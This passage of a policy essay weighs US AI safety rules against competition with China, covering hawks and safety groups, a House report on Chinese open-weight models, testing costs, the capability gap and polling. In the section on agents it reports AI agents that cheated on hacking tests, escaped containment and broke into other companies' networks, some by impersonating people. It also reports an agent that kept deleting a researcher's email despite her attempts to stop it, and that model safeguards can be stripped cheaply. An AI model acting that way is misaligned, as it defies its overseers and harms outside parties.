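If China were far behind, the two camps would disagree about a slowdown. PauseAI would still want one, because the system it fears might come from an American company. A hawk would have no reason to negotiate with a rival that posed no threat. He might tolerate an American pause, since the United States would lose little by it, but his fear of China would not lead him to ask for one.

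Some hawks would accept limits on AI if China accepted the same ones and America could verify them. Mark Beall (2025) told the House committee on China that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a deal might be possible with proper verification. In the same testimony, he wanted America to outcompete China commercially and militarily. His views therefore overlap with the safety camp's, but only narrowly, because he would accept restraint on superintelligence, whereas PauseAI might want to stop much of the commercial work that leads to it.

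Other advocates would refuse even then, including libertarians whose objection to AI rules has nothing to do with China. The America First Policy Institute does propose talks with China, but the talks would be meant to keep China from using dangerous AI against Americans. The institute's agenda starts from the principle that America must outpace the world.

A slowdown delays American firms, so anyone who supports only policies that don't slow those firms must reject it. Hawks like Beall can accept a delay if China's is at least as long, because they fear falling behind. People who fear loss of control don't, in principle, require China to slow down too, though they may think an agreement pointless if Chinese developers ignore it. Advocates who won hawks' support for model security should not expect the same support for a pause.

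### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, says they also considered whether American firms had to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

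The chairmen's foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) raises at least three fears, chiefly dependence. American carriers bought telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect Chinese models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also say that Chinese developers copied American models through fraudulent accounts, and that some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

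Misuse is the third fear. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had withheld from general release five months earlier. Users could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In South Korea, an attacker who breached several banks used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

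A safety group could use all of this evidence about misuse, but it would disagree with the chairmen about remedies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, evaluating them systematically, and launching an American open-weight initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill with a similar aim. Replacing Zhipu's model with an equally good American open-weight model would end the dependence, but a criminal could download the American model and strip its safeguards just as easily. Someone who fears misuse therefore has reason to want tests or limits for both.

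If Chinese models were far behind, American companies would have little reason to use them, and much of the chairmen's case would disappear. But the danger from a capable American open-weight model would remain. In their foreword, the chairmen mention superintelligence as something America is racing to build and do not discuss loss of control.

The limits could also hurt American defenders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with American models, but their guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. The chairmen's proposed ban covers only federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, so most companies could still use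 such models, but a broader ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2.

Still, some hawks reason about this market much as safety groups reason about frontier developers. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. If he is right, voluntary guidance will not be enough for buyers choosing a Chinese model or for developers deciding how long to test an American one.

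### Agents that attacked other companies

*Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, the America First Policy Institute's September 2026 report on escaped agents, concerns a danger that came from American laboratories. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained that the agents were supposed to complete hacking tests. Some tried to cheat and, without instructions from any foreign adversary, left the test environment and broke into other companies' networks, in some cases by impersonating people.

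The safety camp sees such events as early cases of loss of control. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned on Fox Business of swarms of AI systems committing cybercrimes. The America First Policy Institute described the same events as cyberattacks and looked for ways to prevent them.

The two descriptions are more alike than their vocabulary suggests. In May, Crovitz and colleagues had listed misbehavior by agents as a security problem, alongside poisoning and attackers hijacking agents. They wrote that agents misbehave because developers lack the technical means to guarantee reliable behavior, and the safety camp gives the same explanation. In one of their examples, an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and continued despite her attempts to stop it.

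But they wanted to solve the problem so that companies, agencies and the armed forces would adopt agents faster. An engineer who sees the incident as a security failure will build a stronger test environment. A researcher who sees it as a loss of control will also ask why training produced a model that breaks rules to finish a task, and will expect a more capable model to defeat the stronger environment too. Both want containment and incident reports today. If a later model escaped the improved containment, the researcher might want to stop training more capable ones, but the institute has given no sign that it would.

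The America First Policy Institute's concern about this danger does not depend on China, since American agents would be just as likely to escape if China were far behind or had the same rules. It is less clear how much the institute would give up to reduce the danger. Four days after the report, it asked the government to rely on existing powers. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also pairs a federal role in national security with "proactive deregulation", meaning the removal of rules before they cause shortages of resources such as energy. The institute has largely accepted the safety camp's account of why agents misbehave, but not that camp's view of what to give up in response.

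### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle described a tactical alliance between two groups that never had to meet. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, had a financial reason to help keep the bans, which closed their legal competitors for a day. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay, casting people who fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want rules to keep out competitors as the bootleggers.

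The theory fits some of these alliances. American companies that sell closed models would gain customers from a ban on Chinese models, and hawks supply the public reason for it. The theory also fits campaigns against rules, if the American Edge Project's warnings about China serve Meta's interest in lighter regulation.

Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model fits the alliance between hawks and safety groups badly, because most of the hawks do not stand to profit from testing or model security. Both groups are Baptists in Yandle's sense, meaning that they support these measures out of conviction, but they have different beliefs about what is dangerous. Studying their financial interests would therefore help little in predicting when the alliance will split.

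The Sunday ban also kept serving both groups that supported it, and neither learned anything new from it. AI tests and incident reports, by contrast, produce findings that can split an alliance. Company interests also don't consistently favor one side. OpenAI supported the voluntary testing order in May after asking for protection from state safety rules, and the House chairmen's open-weight initiative would create new low-cost competitors for the companies that a ban on Chinese models would help.

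## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

A China hawk who supports testing might stop supporting it if the tests delayed American models for long. Advocates of light regulation have rarely estimated how long the delay would be, and it depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time. Testing a model costs little compared with training it. Licensing takes time that a developer can't easily make up by spending more. If only the United States observed a ban on superintelligence, it could lose its entire lead.

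### What testing and disclosure would cost

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sides with the safety camp, tried to put a number on the cheaper requests in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He had in mind bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These ask the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. His estimate, which uses figures from 2025, has six steps:

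1. America has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years.
2. Two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allows $25 million for the same work.
3. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. At the lower figure, testing adds 0.1%.
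4. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested a total of about 1%.
5. He adds another 1% for what he expects safety groups to request next, which is outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.
6. A 2% cost reduces a tenfold advantage to about 9.8.

The last step is easier to judge in days. Suppose that each equal multiplication of computing power is worth the same amount of time. The time lost is then the whole lead multiplied by log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.98), which is 0.0088. For a lead of one to two years, that comes to between three and six days. The same formula shows what happens if Alexander's numbers are wrong:

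| Starting advantage | Cost of rules | Advantage afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10 times | 10% | 9 times | 17 to 33 days |
| 10 times | Ten rules at 10% each | 3.5 times | 5.5 to 11 months |
| 2 times | 2% | 1.96 times | 3 to 6 days |

Alexander himself raises the possibility shown in the third row, that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that many such rules accumulate. The United States would then lose nearly half its lead. This is the best version of Cruz's objection to "supposedly benign" rules, but it depends on both a large error and many laws.

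The burden also depends on the size of the company. If a developer spends $1 billion on training instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million of testing adds 2.5%, and the tenfold allowance for staff and delay would bring this to 25%. A rule that is trivial for OpenAI could be a serious burden for a small competitor, which is a good reason to apply such laws only to the largest developers.

Alexander's estimate is weaker where it counts delay as a percentage of training costs. A company can make up for a 1% expense by buying more chips, but it has no way to recover three months spent waiting for an official.

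Alexander concedes that other kinds of regulation could hurt more than safety rules. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law burdens thousands of small organizations, some of which might never adopt AI as a result. Alexander thinks China hopes to win on adoption, by putting slightly worse models to work in factories and drones sooner. If he is right, the deregulatory camp has a stronger case against rules on the use of AI than against safety tests at a few laboratories.

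Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that governments can locate are harder to smuggle into China. Alexander expects a small accident would provoke much harsher laws, so a modest rule that prevented one could save the industry time. He gives no figures for these benefits, and they might not exceed even the small costs he estimates.

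Chip policy matters far more in his calculation. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 10 to 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on smuggling, but only about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips. By the formula above, falling from a tenfold to a twofold advantage would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. Someone who fears a 2% testing cost because of China should worry much more about chip sales, unless they think, as David Sacks does, that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

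### How far behind China is

Most measurements of the models themselves show a shorter lead than Alexander's one to two years. On an index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, every top model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The American government's testing office found a similar gap in the spring of 2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. It estimated each model's ability from which tasks the model solved, using a scale on which a 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

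DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. CAISI picked its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have seen. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models in general were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

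*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 3, 2026) has the most recent figure. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models.

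The 93-day gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. The gap grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release and then drops, so a politician can get a smaller or larger number by choosing the date. Raschka also compares only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

The race looks even closer when measured in percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) says the report put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). A gap of a few percent can still take months to close and can hide a large gap in a particular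 skill. When the British and American governments assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in July, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

The evidence therefore supports a US lead of roughly three to eight months in publicly available models at the end of 2026, and a larger one in some dangerous skills. The lead could soon grow. Zhipu has missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, which a Commerce Department rule of November 19 restricts. Both details come from unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip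 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The shorter the US lead, the fewer days the cost of testing takes off it. If a tenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only eight months, a 2% testing cost shortens that lead by about two days. But a fixed delay, such as a three-month review, uses up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one.

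### Abiri's three assumptions

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, says the argument for giving up rules to gain speed works only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules actually slow development, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

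He cites the website Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gives the better answer, as evidence that the American lead is not durable. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though America had about ten times the computing power and, in 2024, $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the convergence to cheaper training methods, open publication of models, and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs.

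AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. The review found that Chinese organizations are also using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own models.

But Abiri's figures end just after DeepSeek released R1, when *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between open and closed models at its smallest. Stanford's figure a year later was a percentage point higher. Abiri is right that any one model's advantage lasts only months, but the United States has stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index since 2023 by repeatedly building better models.

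His evidence on whether regulation slows innovation comes mostly from other industries. Companies that tested products in a supervised program run by Britain's financial regulator got authorization 40% faster and raised more money. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he blames Europe's lag in technology on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy more than on digital regulation.

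These examples show that a rule need not slow an industry, but they give little indication of how long a bioweapons test would delay a frontier model. Companies that a regulator accepts into a special program may already be better than their competitors. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early evidence from AI regulation, although the survey was about digital assets. And he concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking law that he says raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. His argument therefore supports well-designed rules, but it doesn't establish that Congress would write them.

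On security, Abiri expects unregulated AI to help with cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term. After that, it could guide small groups through designing and spreading a pathogen, which only a few state laboratories could once do. In the long term, countries racing to build AGI might deploy systems they cannot control.

His point about rapid diffusion makes these dangers more pressing, because whatever an American company builds will soon be available to others. It also complicates his argument. If a Chinese laboratory can publish an equally capable open-weight model a few months later, an American rule delays criminals' access only by those months. Hospitals and DNA suppliers could use that time to prepare if someone had tested the American model and warned them. This is a stronger argument for testing and reporting than for keeping one company's model off the market.

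A supporter of deregulation could also use the shrinking gap to argue against Abiri. A three-month delay would erase an eighth of America's lead if that lead were two years, but all of it if it were only three months. Sacks drew this kind of conclusion from Kimi K3.

Whether that reply works depends on what a country gains by being first for a few months. Aschenbrenner thought a short lead could be militarily decisive once AI systems began to improve themselves. Someone who agrees has reason to fear even brief delays, but also more reason to fear losing control of such a system. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, a country that spent three months in second place would lose little besides some sales. Abiri acknowledges that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but neither a 2% gap nor a 9% gap shows whether it would.

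### Requests that cost time

The table ranks the safety camp's requests roughly by how much of the US lead each would use up. The first three rows follow Alexander's estimate, and the last three are simple calculations based on a lead of three to eight months.

| Request | Main cost | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans | Staff time | Too small to measure |
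| Testing and reporting | 0.1% to 1% of training costs | A few days |
| Outside audits and chip tracking | Perhaps another 1% | A few days, or a gain if smuggling falls |
| Stronger model security | Slower research, by an unknown amount | A loss or a gain, depending on thefts prevented |
| Licensing before release | Weeks to about ten months per model | Small in research, larger in sales |
| Coordinated slowdown | Later benefits from AI | None if China slows equally |
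| Ban on superintelligence | Giving up its benefits | Gone in three to eight months if China continues alone |

Unlike testing, licensing makes the developer wait for permission. The order that Trump rejected in May 2026 offered voluntary reviews of up to 90 days. If a law made such reviews compulsory and officials always used the full period, customers would receive American models about three months later. That delay is nearly as long as the gap Raschka measured and more than a third as long as the gap CAISI measured.

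Requiring officials to review a model before its release would hurt American sales more than American research. The developer could use the model internally and train the next one during the review, so the delays would not add up from model to model. Chinese developers who train on American models' answers would also have to wait. But customers could switch to a Chinese model such as Kimi in the meantime, which matters to people who measure victory by market share. Requiring a license before training would set American companies back much more, because it would also delay their research.

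Much depends on how fast officials work. Abiri argues that good procedures save time, citing the Food and Drug Administration, which cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set up fees and deadlines. But 9.9 months is still longer than every recent estimate given above of the gap between American and Chinese AI, except the upper end of the range for private tests. An AI license modeled on even these faster drug reviews could therefore put American products behind Chinese ones.

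In principle, a coordinated slowdown would affect both countries equally. If America is eight months ahead and both countries halve their pace, China would need 16 months to reach America's present level, and America would still be ahead by the same amount of capability. If only America halved its pace, China would catch up in 16 months, or in six if America's lead is really three months. Almost all the risk to the lead therefore comes from the difficulty of verifying that China has slowed down too.

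A complete pause would be harder to keep equal between the two countries. If neither trained larger models but China kept improving its chips, China could resume in a stronger position. Alexander points out that even PauseAI mainly asks for an international pause, under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Critics who calculate how much of its lead America would lose by pausing alone are therefore mostly attacking a policy that PauseAI does not recommend.

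For a ban on superintelligence, the danger of acting alone depends on whether China would go on to build it.

### What China wants and what it regulates

Chinese leaders say openly that they are competing in AI. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri takes such statements as signs of a zero-sum contest for national survival. Yet the official account of the April meeting includes a call for AI "strongly oriented toward applications", and none of the Chinese statements Abiri quotes sets superintelligence as a goal.

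Chinese government plans also give priority to adoption over superintelligence, though a country can pursue both. The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 set targets for AI use, including adoption rates above 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for carrying out that initiative in full.

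Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts being one to two years behind in models and tries to win through applications while it learns to make its own chips, which Chinese planners expect to take ten years. He argues that leaders who expected superintelligence soon would not be so calm about the delay. He makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, so at least one leading Chinese developer may have aims that the government does not share.

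Spending also suggests that China is not making an all-out attempt. The latest Stanford report put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Alexander says the American boom in data centers has no Chinese equivalent. But private investment figures leave out state funding, which pays for much of China's technology policy. Export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending on computing power does not prove a lack of ambition.

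China regulates its AI developers. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and require security assessments, algorithm registration and adherence to "core socialist values". Abiri cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that a mandatory assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. That delay is longer than the review Trump rejected, and it contradicts the claim that Chinese companies face almost no rules.

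But regulators softened the draft rules before issuing the final version in July 2023, dropping a proposal to license every service in advance and a requirement that all output be accurate. Most leading models later cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Much of what the rules still require concerns political content, so a Chinese company could comply without ever testing whether its model helps people make a pathogen.

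Officials in Beijing have also begun to warn of other dangers. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited AI-assisted hacking and data leaks as well as threats to the party's ideology, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). China's leaders want to speed up development and control the risks, much as the White House did in its Action Plan.

Hawks can reply that aims change quickly. The engineers and data centers that serve an applications strategy could also work on superintelligence, and a visible American breakthrough might persuade Beijing to redirect them. Abiri notes that outsiders must infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and revised rules because its deliberations are closed. Washington might therefore learn of a change months after it happened, and that delay could be longer than the American lead.

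This is a strong objection to a ban or a long pause without verification, but a weaker one to testing. China could change its aims in a week, but it would still have to obtain the computing power. An American developer that had spent a few extra days testing each model would be in nearly the same position as one that had not.

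## What voters say when safety is set against beating China

When Trump refused to sign the testing order in May 2026, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Pollsters have asked Americans to make a similar choice, and most Americans choose safety, although most also want America to lead.

### The importance of leading

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults that RAND funded itself, partly with philanthropic gifts. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Some 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10. RAND gave no results by party.

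Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults taken a year later, from June 22 to 28, 2026. Only 43% said it was extremely or very important for America to be the world's leader in developing AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Another 34% of all respondents called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. A 6 on RAND's scale is probably closer to "somewhat" than to "very", so the two surveys may have found much the same opinion, even though interest in the lead seems much weaker in Pew's.

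Americans also worry about China developing better AI than the United States. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), 75% were concerned about this, including 45% who were extremely concerned. The institute surveyed 1,254 adults in late May and early June and asked about half of them the questions on China. Slightly more people were concerned about the Chinese government buying American land (80%) and China's role in the fentanyl trade (82%). RAND had earlier found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It concluded that this worry came mostly from people's general view of China.

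Some Americans reject the idea of an AI race with China when a survey offers that option. The American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), conducted by YouGov in early May, asked 1,000 Americans how important it was to win the race. Half said winning was very or somewhat important, while a quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race and everyone benefits from technological progress. Among Republicans, 49% said winning was very important, compared with 21% of Democrats. Another 35% of Democrats said AI was not a race. American Compass is a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced chips to China, so it had no obvious motive to make the race look unimportant.

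### When voters have to choose

When pollsters ask about AI safety and staying ahead of China separately, people can say they want both. Asking them to choose between the two shows which they would give up.

Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the company had asked about the risk of slower innovation rather than the risk of losing the lead to China. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (Change Research, 2025) reports that 62% wanted strict rules and 20% wanted fewer. Most Republicans in that survey wanted strict rules,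 and 80% considered America's lead over China worth preserving.

Most adults in a Gallup survey wanted both safety rules and an American lead in AI. Gallup worked on the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have held both views.

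Other pollsters set the choice up differently:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that offered a careful approach to manage risks or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran it together.
- Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports a poll by Scott Rasmussen, who asked which was the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead.
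- Politico's *Poll* (2026) compared Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement with those who do not. They chose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China developed faster, and beating China, even with fewer safeguards.
- AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) offered government review of advanced models or a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. The institute favors caution.

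| Source | Date | Sample | Safety | Speed or the lead | Republicans choosing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | 2,299 voters | 62% | 20% | Majority |
| Balara | December 2025 | 1,001 voters | About 80% | About 20% | Majority |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026 | 1,000 voters | 43% | 33% | 48% |
| Politico | May 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | 42% | 42% | – |
| Politico | May 2026 | Other Trump voters | 54% | – | – |
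| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 69% | 19% | 62% |

Every group put safety first except MAGA voters, who split evenly. Those voters are also the closest to Trump, so he risked less with his own supporters by rejecting the order than the national figures suggest. Even so, only 13% of all Trump voters told Politico's pollsters that the federal government should leave AI to the market. Dean Ball, who led the writing of America's AI Action Plan, said Republican voters mostly did not accept the idea that no regulation was best.

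The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other artists, commissioned a poll on AI rules and competition with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March that guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. This result shows which goals are more popular, but it does not show which ones voters would give up, because a voter who supports both could still choose leading China if only one were possible.

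The forced choices also exaggerate how much many safety rules would reduce the lead over China. Voters in the April survey accepted the possible loss of the lead, whereas testing and reporting would probably shorten it by a few days. A voter who accepts the larger loss should accept the smaller one. But a senator can infer little about support for a ten-month licensing process from a majority for "stricter rules", because no pollster asked about one.

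### How wording tilts the answer

Support for a policy can depend more on the alternatives offered than on the policy itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 63% supported a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% of the same respondents chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both cite this survey as evidence for their side.

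Responses also depend on which option the question ties to national security. In June 2024, the institute asked respondents to choose between moving as fast as possible and a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME reported that 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred the careful approach. Politico instead presented China as a reason to hurry, and MAGA voters were evenly split. The polls were two years apart and sampled different groups, so wording may not account for the whole difference.

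America's New Majority Project, the polling project of former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people twice whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. At first, 66% preferred limits and 19% preferred allowing it. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred allowing rapid development. The threat of China moved opinion toward the deregulators' position, but not enough to give it a majority. Respondents may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollster wanted, and they heard no counterargument.

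Sponsors can also write questions that are hard to disagree with. In a July 2025 poll of Trump voters for the Human Artistry Campaign, 87% agreed that developers should get artists' permission to train on their work and that "effective guardrails" should protect people from exploitation, according to Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025). Few people would oppose protecting others from exploitation. The AI Policy Institute obtained 84% agreement with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Someone who doubts the risk but wants Congress to be careful can't express both views by agreeing or disagreeing with that statement.

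A sponsor's interests do not always predict the result, however. Gallup's partner promotes competitiveness, yet their survey found one of the largest majorities for safety rules. Respondents also favored safeguards in surveys that did not offer a choice between safety and beating China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in another Fox News poll, from May, voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. Among Republicans, 77% chose protection.

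Republican opinion on cooperation with other countries is less clear. About 60% of Republicans told Fox's pollsters that America should regulate AI independently. A month later, 49% told the AI Policy Institute that they supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 33% opposed it. The institute compared such standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, which may have made them sound more familiar. It also warned that China might continue without restrictions.

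### What experiments have tested

Polls that use different wordings usually also differ in date and sample. An experiment can isolate a message's effect by giving different messages to randomly assigned groups.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey on this question, published in 2019 by researchers then at Oxford. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages: that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or that it could cause such a war and AI should serve all of humanity. Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI, even if that risked worsening the race, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

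Only the plain warning about war, which quoted Elon Musk, changed answers much, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist message had no clear effect, perhaps because all participants had already read about an arms race. The experiment therefore cannot show how talk of a race affects people who have not heard any. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so people who wanted to keep up with China were about as likely as others to want cooperation.

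For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, relied on government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. These features were combined at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one changed a proposal's chances of being chosen.

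A proposal that favored safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that favored innovation. That effect was about four times as large as the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was especially strong in America, Britain and Germany, and across the whole sample it did not depend on political leaning. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. But none of the features concerned a rival country, so an American could choose safety without thinking about China.

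*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tests whether voters reward politicians for their positions on AI, using a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Toscano later signed the Humans First letter. Each respondent heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Respondents also read quotations without being told who said them. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks that America should help its companies win and remove red tape, and 21% disagreed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI builders must cultivate moral discernment. The survey found modest support for the deregulatory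 position, but the candidate experiment did not mention China.

Other research suggests that safety campaigners may do better with different subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk the least.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August whose members rated a script as they listened. Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did not persuade conservatives that AI could be catastrophic. In the next round, an account of the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face replaced the warnings and was much more persuasive. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules but distrusted "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing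 would bind China if America regulated itself, though most of them favored a binding international agreement. The groups were small and heard different scripts on different days, so their reactions are useful for generating ideas but not for measuring effects.

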